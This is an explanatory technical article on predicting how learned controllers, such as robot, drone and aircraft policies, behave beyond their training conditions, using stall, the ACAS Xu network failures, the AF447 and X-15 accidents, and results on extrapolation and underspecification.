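# Predicting how learned controllers behave outside their training regime: data-fitted rules and mechanistic models

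## Learned controllers, their training regime and what is to be predicted

A controller is a rule that turns observations into actions, such as an autopilot or the neural network that moves a robot arm. Roboticists often call a controller a policy. A controller is learned if training on data or on a reward set its parameters. Developers test learned controllers mostly in conditions that resemble training, then deploy them where roads are wetter, loads are heavier or objects are unfamiliar. Researchers try to predict how a controller will behave in such conditions by fitting rules to its past behaviour or by modelling the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

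### Controller, plant and closed loop

The first lecture of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* explains the parts of a control system using a household thermostat. The plant is the system under control, here the house. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller uses that measurement to drive an actuator, the furnace, which acts on the plant by heating it. The heat changes the sensor's next reading. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for a textbook on feedback, calls systems connected in such a cycle a closed loop. If the furnace ran on a timer instead, the loop would be open.

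Simple algebra shows why the closed loop needs separate study. Suppose that the controller multiplies the error by a number C and that the plant multiplies whatever reaches it by a number P. With R for the wanted output, Y for the actual output and D for a disturbance, the controller sends U = C(R − Y) and the plant returns Y = P(U + D). Substituting one into the other gives

Y = [PC / (1 + PC)] R + [P / (1 + PC)] D.

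With P = 1, C = 9 and no disturbance, the output settles at 90 per cent of the target. If P is halved, as if the furnace had lost half its power, the output falls only to about 82 per cent of the target, whereas without feedback it would halve. Feedback can therefore keep a controller working despite a change in the plant that its designer never considered. According to FBSwiki, it can also make a system unstable, so that a small disturbance no longer produces a small error.

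Engineers train a controller by imitation when they have examples of good behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes how this works in robot manipulation. Human operators demonstrate tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee, and training adjusts a neural network until it maps the robot's sensor data to commands like the operators'. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The controller tries actions, usually in simulation, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm changes the controller's parameters to raise the score.

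Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) combined the two methods in *RAPTOR*. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) and trained a separate controller for each by reinforcement learning. The reward fell with distance from the target, misalignment and abrupt changes of command, and leaving the permitted region subtracted 100 points. They then trained one small network (2,084 parameters) to imitate all 1,000 controllers. The network keeps a memory between time steps, which lets it adjust to the drone it is flying.

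### Training regime and operating envelope

The training regime is the range of states, inputs and plant conditions that the training data cover. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the closed loop does its task safely. The two are easily confused because evidence about the envelope usually comes from tests inside the training regime. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in use and those in training. It can come from outside, or from the controller's own actions when small errors add up and carry the system into states the training data do not cover.

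The quadrotor network can control drones that differ from those in its training. Eschmann and colleagues trained it on drones with a thrust-to-weight ratio (maximum thrust divided by weight) of at most 5, then ran it on a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12. It kept the drone under control and followed fast trajectories, though with a substantial error in height. On a real drone, they replaced up to three of the two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. The network still flew the drone well, although the four motors and propellers on each training drone had identical thrust.

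An envelope has a definite edge only once someone has stated what counts as doing the task. A ratio of 12 lies inside the envelope if the task is stable flight, but the height error probably puts it outside if the task is accurate altitude.

A description of how conditions differ from training is not enough to predict whether a controller will succeed. Controllers trained without slopes, for example, have both succeeded and failed on them. In *GRoQ-LoCO* (2025), several four-legged robots with such controllers climbed smooth and rough slopes of up to 40 degrees. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a walking robot with a controller trained only on flat ground fell in nine of ten trials, within a couple of seconds of starting to climb an incline. A second controller, trained with varied friction and robot properties but still without inclines, fell in some trials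 and succeeded in others.

Learned controllers can also fail inside their training regime. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a very large table of turn advisories, then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the space. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined these networks over the ranges of distance, speed and angle used in their training. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commands a turn that takes it back in. The encounters start just outside the range at which the system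 becomes active, but the network issues the advisories that lead to collision within that range.

A failure that was already present in the training environment has a different diagnosis from a failure under distribution shift. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* excludes such problems from misgeneralization, whether the developers missed them because they were rare or saw them and accepted them. The boundary is less clear in practice. Agia points out that a robot's situation can fall within the span of its training data but in a region where examples are too sparse to support reliable behaviour. A list of minimum and maximum values will not reveal such a gap.

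### Two kinds of model and three things to model

A data-fitted rule is a predictor chosen because it matches observed behaviour, without any claim about what produces that behaviour. A mechanistic model is a predictor built from the parts and interactions thought to produce the behaviour. For both kinds, it matters whether the model describes the plant, the closed loop, or the network inside the controller.

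Take the plant first. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied the J-turn, in which a car travelling in reverse spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. They describe the car's sideways motion and its rotation by two equations:

m(dv/dt + ur) = F₁ + F₂ and I(dr/dt) = aF₁ − bF₂.

Here m is the mass, u the forward speed, v the sideways speed, r the rate of rotation and I the resistance to rotation. F₁ and F₂ are the sideways forces of the front and rear tyres, which act at distances a and b from the centre of gravity. The model also caps each tyre's total force at the road's friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. One can lower the friction coefficient and calculate how much turning force remains, even if nobody has driven the car on a road that slippery. A data-fitted model of the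 same plant might be a regression that predicts the car's subsequent motion from logged steering and speed. If every log came from dry asphalt, the regression would have no friction term to change.

The simplest data-fitted rule for the closed loop is a success rate, which assumes that future runs of the controller will go like the many already observed. Bak and Tran built a mechanistic model instead. They divided all possible collisions into small cells and ran the equations of flight backwards by one second. From the resulting positions, they kept those in which the networks issue the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this step until no predecessors remained or until they reached a legitimate starting position, which meant they had found a path from an ordinary encounter to a crash.

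Models of the network do not include the plant. Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers in the quadrotor network's memory. It explained about 95 per cent of the variance on held-out data. This is good evidence that the memory holds information about the ratio, but weaker evidence about how the network uses it. A mechanistic model would follow the calculation through the layers and weights. Much of the formal work on ACAS Xu does this, aiming to prove, for instance, that the network will command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers a single run of the network. Whether the aircraft collide also depends on how they respond to the turn and what the networks advise in the following seconds, so the closed loop can be unsafe even if a network has every property its designers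 asked for.

The two kinds of model differ in degree. Predicting from a success rate assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, and the formula for the drone's memory assumes a linear relation. The equations for the car contain constants for tyre stiffness and friction that somebody has to measure or estimate. They also hold only in a limited regime, because they assume small angles and a tyre force proportional to slip. A J-turn works the tyres at their friction limit, where Chandra Shekar and colleagues say that tyre models lose accuracy. The researchers used the equations to choose which conditions to test, and a fuller simulator and a real car to determine the outcomes. Many engineers use a hybrid model, which adds a data-fitted correction to a mechanistic model to account for what the equations miss.

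### Three questions of rising difficulty

*How much will performance drop?* The answer is a single number, usually an average over many trials. Performance in training conditions is a poor guide to it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared three ways of training a robot to pick up and place objects, all with similar success in familiar conditions. With unfamiliar objects or starting poses outside the training range, success fell sharply for the method that used only real demonstrations and least for the one that added reinforcement learning in simulation.

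The J-turn controller's developers had reported 90.11 per cent success on dry asphalt from one starting condition. Across 1,152 simulated trials with varied weather, starting state and other settings, Chandra Shekar and colleagues accepted 16.9 per cent as successful. They attribute almost all of the gap to the test conditions, but two of the settings they varied, the reverse speed at which steering begins and the heading at which the car counter-steers, belong to the controller's own schedule. Some trials therefore tested a detuned controller as well as a changed road, and the average does not separate the two effects.

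A drop in the score does not show what the controller will do instead. In the J-turn trials, it failed in two different ways, turning the car too little in 57.8 per cent of trials and too far in about 23 per cent. Plaut describes a starker example, from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still skilfully jumping gaps and avoiding enemies. A forecast of lower reward would have been correct, but it would have left out the most important fact, that the agent remained competent at something else.

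Training data may never settle this second question. Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then encounters a vase there. The training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Two controllers with identical training records could treat the vase differently. Predicting what a particular robot will do therefore requires either testing it with vases or knowing something about what its network learned in training.

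The operator of a learned controller wants to know in advance the condition at which its behaviour will change, much as a pilot wants to know the angle at which a wing's lift stops rising and begins to fall. This boundary is hard to predict because it may lie where there are few or no observations. Agia adds that the failures of learned robot controllers may occur abruptly and without clear warning. If so, a gentle decline in earlier trials, or no decline, is little help in locating them.

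ACAS Xu shows how far off an estimate based on observed failures can be. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft were also closing vertically. Every failure involved a slow aircraft, flying at 343 feet per second or less. A rule fitted to those failures would have limited the danger to speeds below roughly that level. But working backwards from collisions, Bak and Tran found a crash at 964 feet per second. They also proved that no collision occurs between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, not for the original networks.

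When several conditions vary, the failure boundary may not be a single number. An engineer can look for the critical values of friction and speed one at a time if the two affect the outcome independently, but if they interact, the engineer has to vary both together to find where the controller fails.

### Scoring a prediction

A prediction counts only if its author fixes it before the test and then compares it with the result. The 16.9 per cent measured for the J-turn could have tested a prediction if somebody had written down an expected figure first. For a drop in performance, the score is the difference between the expected and observed success rates. A prediction of behaviour must specify the behaviour, such as "runs to the wall", and a prediction of a threshold must include a value and a margin of error.

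The criterion for success also needs to be fixed in advance. Chandra Shekar and colleagues required the car to turn within 10 degrees of 180 and to stay within set limits on rotation and sliding during the last half second. Training had scored only the final heading, collisions and jerk. The setting that did worst by their criterion did best under a looser score based on the final heading.

Predictions of rare failures need more careful scoring, because overall accuracy barely reflects whether a predictor catches them. In level flight, random simulation of ACAS Xu produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, so a predictor that always answered "safe" would be wrong only about once in 88,000 encounters but would miss every collision. Agia avoids this problem when scoring alarms meant to detect a robot's failure as it develops. He calibrates the alarm on a small set of successful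 runs before the test. He then separately reports the share of failed runs in which it sounded and the share of successful runs in which it stayed silent, along with how early it sounded.

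## Stall: when a control rule stops working at the edge of the envelope

A wing lifts an aircraft by pushing air downwards. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It differs from the pitch angle, which is how far the nose points above the horizon. An aircraft dropping flat has a level nose but a very large angle of attack, because the air reaches it from below.

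Engineers write lift as

L = ½ρV²S C_L,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed and S the wing area. The lift coefficient C_L carries the effect of the wing's shape and angle of attack, and a plot of C_L against the angle is the lift curve. At small angles the air follows the upper surface to the rear edge of the wing. The flow is then attached, and the lift curve is close to a straight line. Beyond a critical angle, as Smith (2025), in *Breaking the Stall*, explains, the flow separates from the wing and lift drops abruptly. This is stall.

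Separation begins in the thin layer of air next to the surface, which friction has slowed. Towards the rear of the wing, this layer flows into rising pressure, and the rise becomes steeper as the angle of attack grows. At some point the slow air stops and reverses, and the faster air above it no longer follows the wing. On some wings, the flow reattaches only after the pilot has lowered the angle several degrees below the critical value. Over that range, lift depends on both the present angle and whether the wing has just stalled, a dependence on history that engineers call hysteresis.

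### A straight line fitted below the peak

In this hypothetical example, a wing's lift coefficient rises by 0.1 per degree of angle of attack, from zero at 0 degrees to 1.5 at 15 degrees, then falls steadily to 1.0 at 20 degrees. An analyst with measurements between 0 and 10 degrees would fit the line C_L = 0.1α, with α in degrees, and it would pass through every point. At 20 degrees the line predicts 2.0, twice the true value. More measurements in that range would make the estimated slope more precise but would not reveal the peak at 15 degrees.

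The change in the slope of the lift curve harms a controller more than the loss of lift does. Suppose the rule "if sinking, raise the nose" raises the nose whenever lift is less than weight and lowers it whenever lift is greater. At its present speed, the aircraft needs a lift coefficient of 1.2, which it gets at either 12 or 18 degrees. Near 12 degrees the rule works because one more degree adds 0.1 to the coefficient, which stops the sinking. Just past 18 degrees, one more degree reduces the coefficient by 0.1. The aircraft sinks faster, so the rule raises the nose again, which reduces lift further.

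If the speed stays constant and the flow has no hysteresis, the loop returns to 12 degrees from any angle below 18, but from any angle above 18 it keeps raising the nose. The wing stalls at 15 degrees, but the closed loop doesn't fail until 18, because between those angles lift still exceeds weight and the rule lowers the nose, which happens to be the right action.

The outcome also depends on airspeed, because lift is proportional to the square of airspeed. If the aircraft loses 11 per cent of its airspeed, the lift coefficient it needs rises from 1.2 to just over 1.5. No angle of attack produces a coefficient that high, so there is no resting state and the rule raises the nose without limit, whatever the starting angle. Engineers use bifurcation analysis to find where resting states disappear in this way in full aircraft models.

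The threshold in airspeed also moves from one moment to the next. Smith gives the stall speed as

V = √(2W / (ρS C_max cos φ)),

where W is the aircraft's weight, φ its bank angle and C_max the lift coefficient at the critical angle. Banking by 60 degrees raises the stall speed by 41 per cent. Most cockpits do not display the angle of attack, so pilots rely on airspeed instead and have to allow for weight, altitude and bank.

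### A mechanistic theory without a stall

Modelling the mechanism does not necessarily solve the problem. Thin-aerofoil theory calculates lift from the motion of the air and needs no lift measurements at all. It treats the wing section as a thin sheet of small vortices in air without friction. Two conditions determine how strong the vortices are: no air passes through the sheet, and the air leaves the rear edge smoothly. For a flat section of length c from front to back, at a small angle α in radians, they give a total circulation, or net swirl of air around the section, of

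Γ = πcVα.

The lift on each unit of span is ρVΓ, which equals πρcV²α. Dividing by ½ρV²c gives

C_L = 2πα.

A slope of 2π per radian is about 0.11 per degree, close to the slope in the example. At 20 degrees the theory predicts a lift coefficient of 2.2, and the fitted line predicts 2.0. The true value is 1.0, so the theory's prediction is slightly worse.

The theory leaves out viscosity, so solving its equations more accurately would not produce a stall. Without viscosity, air forms no slow layer at the wing's surface that could separate. The theory also assumes that air leaves the rear edge smoothly, which is false for a stalled wing.

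The theory's explicit assumptions still give it one advantage over the fitted line. Somebody who knows that real air is viscous has a reason to distrust the theory at large angles before seeing any data from them. But the theory gives no estimate of the angle at which it starts to fail. According to Smith, manufacturers find the critical angle by testing the aircraft extensively. A hybrid model can include such measurements.

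### What makes a failure stall-like

A failure is stall-like if it begins past a threshold, the usual correction then makes the error worse, and the system can recover only if someone or something stops applying the usual rule and does something else first. In the aircraft example, the pilot must lower the nose while the aircraft is already falling. If there is hysteresis, the pilot must lower it well below the angle at which the stall began.

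Actuator saturation has a threshold, but crossing it does not reverse the effect of a command. When an elevator, the surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft, reaches its mechanical stop, a stronger command has no further effect. Control returns once the command falls back within the elevator's range. Some controllers add up past errors, and the total may take time to clear, so designers usually stop the adding while the actuator is at its limit. Saturation can still lead to a stall-like failure, for instance if an unstable aircraft needs more correction than the elevator can give.

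Gradual degradation has neither the threshold nor the reversal of a stall. Suppose that roughness on the example wing reduces the slope of the lift curve from 0.1 to 0.09 per degree. The aircraft now needs an angle of 13.3 degrees to reach a lift coefficient of 1.2. The control rule still reaches that angle on its own, but with less margin before the peak.

A simple prediction error may not harm control. If the line predicts a lift coefficient of 1.0 at 10 degrees and the actual value is 0.9, raising the nose still adds lift, and feedback corrects the shortfall. The rule depends much more on the sign of the slope than on its size. A model that is 10 per cent wrong everywhere may therefore be good enough to design a safe controller, but a model that is exact up to 15 degrees can still lead to a fatal one if the slope changes sign beyond that angle.

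The definition applies to the closed loop, so how dangerous a wing is can depend on the control rule. A controller that lowers the nose whenever the angle of attack exceeds 15 degrees would avoid the runaway, even with the same lift curve. Predicting a stall-like failure therefore requires knowing both where the plant's response changes and what the controller will do there.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a control mode that, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes, lacked automatic angle-of-attack protection. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, attributes the accident to a chain of events that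 included inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. The aircraft remained stalled until it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilot's nose-up commands both caused the stall and prevented recovery, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). The last recorded values, given in an earlier BEA note, show the aircraft descending at 10,912 feet per minute with a ground speed of 107 knots and its nose 16.2 degrees up. Those speeds imply a path sloping down at about 45 degrees, so the angle of attack, ignoring wind, was about 60 degrees even though the nose pointed only slightly above the horizon.

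The instruments made the correct response hard to find. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, as AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out. Later in the descent the pilot took a step towards recovery by pushing the nose down. The BEA note records that the angle of attack then decreased, the speed readings became valid again and the stall warning came back on.

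This accident is good evidence that the usual correction can deepen a stall, but weaker evidence about why the pilot kept applying it. Smith thinks pilots pull back because thousands of hours of normal flight have taught them to do so when they lose height. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a crew that either took the warnings for false alarms or mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. A pilot who believed the aircraft was too fast would also have had a reason to raise the nose. AIN raises the possibility that the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to point the nose, was commanding nose-up. The flight recorder did not store the display's commands, so investigators had to reconstruct them.

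Another accident Smith describes, the loss of Colgan Air 3407 in the same year, also supports his explanation. A device on that aircraft pushed the control column forward when the wing stalled, and the pilot pulled back against it with 160 pounds of force. Smith also cites an analysis which found that crews responded inappropriately in 46 per cent of airline stall fatalities.

American airline pilots used to train without having to recover from a full stall. They practised recovering at the first stall warning, in a test they knew was coming. A rule issued in 2013 added full stalls, distraction and surprise to simulator training. The death rate in stall accidents has fallen since then, though Smith cautions that the correlation doesn't prove the training was responsible.

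### X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew both in air dense enough for ordinary control surfaces and at the edge of space. The third X-15 had a control system that adjusted its own gains (how strongly it responded to a given error) so that the aircraft would handle much the same throughout its flight. The system had no training data in the modern sense, but like a learned controller, it set parameters that no engineer had fixed in advance.

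On 15 November 1967 the X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA account of the aircraft's systems. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, from which it could in principle have recovered. The control system, its gain still high, then began to pitch the aircraft up and down in growing swings until it broke up, killing Adams. NASA's later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

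The oscillation in the dive fits the definition of a stall-like failure, but its mechanism differs from that of an aerodynamic stall. In dense air each degree of tail movement turns the aircraft harder, so a gain that suits thin air is too strong. Every actuator also has some delay. Past a certain combination of gain and air density, a correction is still acting when the aircraft has already begun to swing back, and it adds to the swing. The tail kept turning the aircraft in the normal direction throughout, so a chart of the plant's response, like the lift curve, would have shown no reversal. To predict the oscillation, an engineer would have had to analyse the controller's gain and timing together with the plant. The system could adjust its own gain, but it did not lower it far enough in time to prevent the failure.

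### Learned controllers near stall

Flight researchers have trained controllers to avoid stall and recover from it. What these controllers can learn about stall depends on the aerodynamic model in the training simulator.

Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, trained a neural network to restrain a pilot who pulls or pushes too hard. The network adds an opposing command to the pilot's, and the flight control system acts on the combined command. Their simulated F-16 took its aerodynamic forces from wind-tunnel tables that NASA published in 1979 for a study of stall and post-stall flight, so the model included behaviour beyond the peak of the lift curve. The researchers set the angle-of-attack limit themselves and penalised the network once the angle passed 90 per cent of it, so the network did not have to discover where the limit lay.

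Training used constant pitch commands and no roll. The researchers then tested pitch commands from 10 degrees per second nose-down to 25 nose-up, in half-degree steps, and the network kept the aircraft within limits, allowing for excursions of less than two seconds. When they added a roll command, the aircraft's motion oscillated and two runs failed. In one rolling manoeuvre that switched from nose-up to nose-down, the network kept the aircraft inside its envelope but a conventional protection scheme did not. These results, all from simulations, show that protection can extend somewhat beyond the training regime but also begins to fail there.

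*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) starts with an aircraft that has already stalled and is in a flat spin. In a flat spin, one wing is more deeply stalled than the other and the aircraft turns like a disc as it falls. The researchers describe the spin as an attracting cycle, a repeating motion that the aircraft settles into and does not leave by itself. Pilots have a special procedure for it: power to idle, ailerons neutral, rudder against the rotation and elevator forward.

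The simulated aircraft was an F-18 modified for research at high angles of attack, and its aerodynamic coefficients varied nonlinearly with that angle. It started at an angle of attack of 71 degrees, turning at about 84 degrees per second, and spun for 30 seconds before the learned controller took over. The reward first favoured slowing the rotation. Once the rates fell below about 10 degrees per second, it also favoured a target angle of attack of 17 degrees. The controller stopped the spin and reached the target, losing about 4,000 feet from a starting height of 8,500.

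The result suggests that reinforcement learning can find a recovery that the ordinary rule lacks, provided that the simulator includes the post-stall forces. The abstract claims that the recovery works from unfamiliar starting conditions, but the paper presents results for only one spin, so it is less clear how widely it works. The commands to the control surfaces also fluctuated rapidly, which Sayyed and colleagues attribute to a reward that did not penalise abrupt changes. They did not test the controller in flight.

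The third controller, which did fly, is a network that van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained to steer a small fixed-wing drone towards another aircraft using a camera (*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*). They name stall as one of their main difficulties, and they discouraged it through the reward instead of modelling flight beyond stall.

Their simulator therefore resembles the line in the worked example. The researchers measured the drone's behaviour in three flights, reaching angles of attack of about 25 degrees, and fitted a formula in which lift rises in proportion to the angle. In training they used

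C_L = 0.31 + 2.90α + 0.50δ,

with α in radians and δ for the elevator's position. With the elevator centred, the formula gives a lift coefficient of 1.6 at 25 degrees and 3.3 at 60 degrees, still rising. Drag rises too, but lift never collapses. The researchers also varied the aircraft's parameters by up to 30 per cent during training to make the controller robust. That produces steeper and shallower lines, none of which has a peak.

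The researchers first ended each simulated flight when the angle of attack passed 25 degrees, which they considered a conservative limit. Many flights ended this way, but the network did not learn to avoid it. They could not penalise every positive angle, since a wing needs some angle to produce lift. The final version applied a penalty that started at 10 degrees and reached its maximum at 60, where the flight ended. According to the values in their appendix, above about 17 degrees the penalty exceeds the largest possible reward for approaching the target.

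In the simulated flight that van Hamersveld and colleagues examine in detail, the angle of attack stayed within 10 degrees. In real flights, the controller intercepted a moving virtual target in four of eight attempts and a real aircraft in three of six. This is good evidence that a controller can fly without a model of stall if it stays well away from stall. How close the real flights came to stall is unknown, because the flight results include distances and control commands but no angles of attack.

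The avoidance is also learned, so it too has a training regime. Training flights began at most 120 metres from the target. When the researchers started simulated flights 150 to 200 metres away, they were surprised that a small share ended in loss of control. At longer ranges, the estimated distance to the target went far beyond the values seen in training and the drone behaved erratically. If a real drone raised its nose past the critical angle at such a moment, its wing would lose lift, whereas the simulated wing would gain it.

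## Why a good fit inside the training regime does not settle behaviour outside it

The straight line in the stall example fitted every lift measurement it was based on but failed past the peak. The same can happen to any rule that an analyst chooses for its fit, because many different processes agree across the training range to within the tolerance of the measurements, and some of them diverge outside it. When noise is large compared with the differences between these processes, no test on data from the range can reliably tell them apart. A good fit therefore does not show which process produced the data, and a forecast for conditions outside the range depends on a further assumption, such as one about the form of the equation.

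Processes that agree on a range and part outside it are easy to construct, because one can copy a curve and bend the copy just past the last measurement. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use a more natural pair, a sine wave and the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

which is the start of the sine's Taylor series. Between −π and π the typical difference between the two is 0.0016, about 0.2 per cent of the size of the wave. At 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is almost 800. Aguilar and colleagues call two processes observationally equivalent if their root-mean-square difference over the training range is no larger than a chosen tolerance.

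### How well a test can separate two candidates

Suppose that an analyst knows the data came from one of two processes, which differ by e (root mean square) over the training range. The analyst has n measurements from that range, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for at least one of the two processes, any test picks the right one with probability at most

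Φ(t/2), where t = e√n / s.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

The proof treats the n measurements as a single point in n-dimensional space. Each process predicts a centre for that point, and noise scatters the point around the centre equally in all directions. The centres are typically e√n apart, because the squared distance between them is the sum of n squared differences. The best possible test chooses the nearer centre. It errs only if noise moves the point more than halfway towards the other centre, measured along the line between them, so it is correct with probability Φ(e√n / 2s). The separation depends on where the measurements fall, but Aguilar and colleagues show that this variation cannot raise the average probability of a correct choice above the bound.

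Take e = 0.01 and s = 0.2. With 400 measurements, t is 1 and the analyst is right at most 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. With 10,000 measurements, t is 5 and the limit rises to 99.4 per cent. More data from inside the range can therefore help, but if e is halved, keeping the same limit takes four times as many measurements. The limit stays at 50 per cent for every sample size only if the processes agree exactly on the range, so that e is zero.

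The bound applies to every method that uses only data from the range, including cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. It is an upper bound, so a real method can do much worse, especially if the true process is not among the candidates. When t is large, the bound is close to 1 and rules out almost nothing.

### Equal training error, unequal error outside

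Aguilar and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design on a sine wave between −π and π. One received the raw input x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3 per cent on the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was still 0.3 per cent for the network given sin x and cos x, but rose to 155.9 per cent for the network given x. These percentages are the average error divided by the average size of the true values, so always predicting zero would give an error of 100 per cent.

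This clearly shows that training error does not reveal error outside the training range, but it is weak evidence that engineers can find suitable inputs in practice, because one of the inputs, sin x, was the answer. The data also contained no noise, so the bound did not limit what a test could achieve, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. A perfect test could have distinguished the sine from the polynomial, but ordinary training did not perform such a test and produced a function that matched neither outside the range.

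An explicit formula did worst outside the training range. SINDy, an equation-discovery method, searches a library of possible terms for a short formula that fits the data. From powers of x up to the ninth, it built a five-term formula whose training error rounded to zero but whose error outside the range exceeded 9,999 per cent. When the data came from the polynomial instead, the same library gave an essentially perfect forecast outside the range. As with thin-aerofoil theory, a reader can at least inspect the formula and notice that a ninth power is implausible for a quantity that has always stayed between −1 and 1.

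Real data gave a similar result. Aguilar and colleagues fitted the orbital periods of 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then predicted the periods of 481 planets further out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the distance and the star's mass. A linear fit to those logarithms had an error of 3.8 per cent on the outer planets. A neural network given the raw distance and mass had errors of 6.9 per cent on the inner planets and 79.0 per cent on the outer ones. Giving the network the logarithms reduced the outer error only to 60.9 per cent, so the right variables were not enough without a model that extrapolated linearly.

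A nearly correct assumption can also look better in training than the correct one. In a test on periodic functions, the researchers gave a network sine and cosine inputs with the frequency wrong by 10 per cent. Its average training error was 0.004, against 0.008 with the exact frequency, but outside the training range its error was about 30 times higher. When four inputs interacted and the network received the exact transformation for only some of them, it did worse outside the training range than a network with no transformation. Hybrid models could have the same problem, because their physical part may be correct for some variables and absent for others.

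### When only the random seed differs

In the sine experiment, the researchers chose the inputs deliberately, but developers also make choices they consider arbitrary, such as the seed for the random numbers that set a network's initial weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained sets of such predictors for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. In every application, they found that predictors with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness.

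D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In underspecification, a good solution and a bad one both fit the training data, and the pipeline can return either. In one case of conflict, a network trained to diagnose skin cancer learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around some of the lesions in its training images. The ink improved accuracy in training, so any network trained well on those images would tend to use it. Repeating the training with new random seeds helps to tell the two apart, because a conflict should produce the same defect each time and underspecification should produce different ones.

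Stress-test results for a learned controller apply to the trained network that was tested, not to the training procedure in general. If an engineer retrains the controller with a new seed, the old results may no longer apply, even if the average score is the same. A good training score can also leave unclear what a controller is pursuing, such as the coin or the right-hand wall in CoinRun.

Agreement among several networks is weaker evidence about their accuracy than disagreement, because networks of the same type can extrapolate in the same way and make the same errors. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained groups of networks on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Far from the data, the networks gave confident wrong answers, including at points where the exact rule could be worked out from the training data.

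### Data from just beyond the boundary

A few measurements outside the training range can be more useful for choosing a model than many inside it. In 300 trials with data from a sine wave, Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among four sets of input features: sine and cosine, powers up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and raw x. Cross-validation on the training range selected the correct set, sine and cosine, in 244 trials and one of the sets of powers in the other 56. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside that range selected the correct set in all 300.

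The researchers also calculated how wide the strip should be. Suppose two candidates differ by at least ru at a distance u past the boundary, for some rate r. Their root-mean-square difference over a strip of width d is then at least rd/√3. If the strip is √3·e/r wide, this difference is at least e, the tolerance used inside the range.

In the earlier numerical example, with e = 0.01, suppose the candidates separate at exactly r = 0.1 per unit. A strip 0.17 units wide meets the condition, but 400 measurements there are only about as useful as 400 inside the range, so the best test is still right 69 per cent of the time. With a strip one unit wide, the difference grows to 0.058, t rises to 5.8 and the best test is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Those 400 measurements are slightly more useful than 10,000 from inside the range.

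The calculation assumes that the candidates begin to diverge at the boundary, but in the stall example they diverge later. The measurements end at 10 degrees, and the fitted line and the true lift curve agree until 15, so new data from 10 to 12 degrees would still support the line. Passing such a test is evidence only against candidates that would have diverged within the tested range. For a controller, collecting the data also means operating the plant in conditions not yet known to be safe.

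### Whether this only restates "no free lunch"

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem states that if every possible assignment of outputs to inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on inputs they have not seen. A critic could object that the argument about training ranges adds nothing to this theorem, since everyone agrees that learning requires assumptions and real processes are not arbitrary tables of outputs. The critic could add that once an analyst assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, the theorem no longer applies and learning works.

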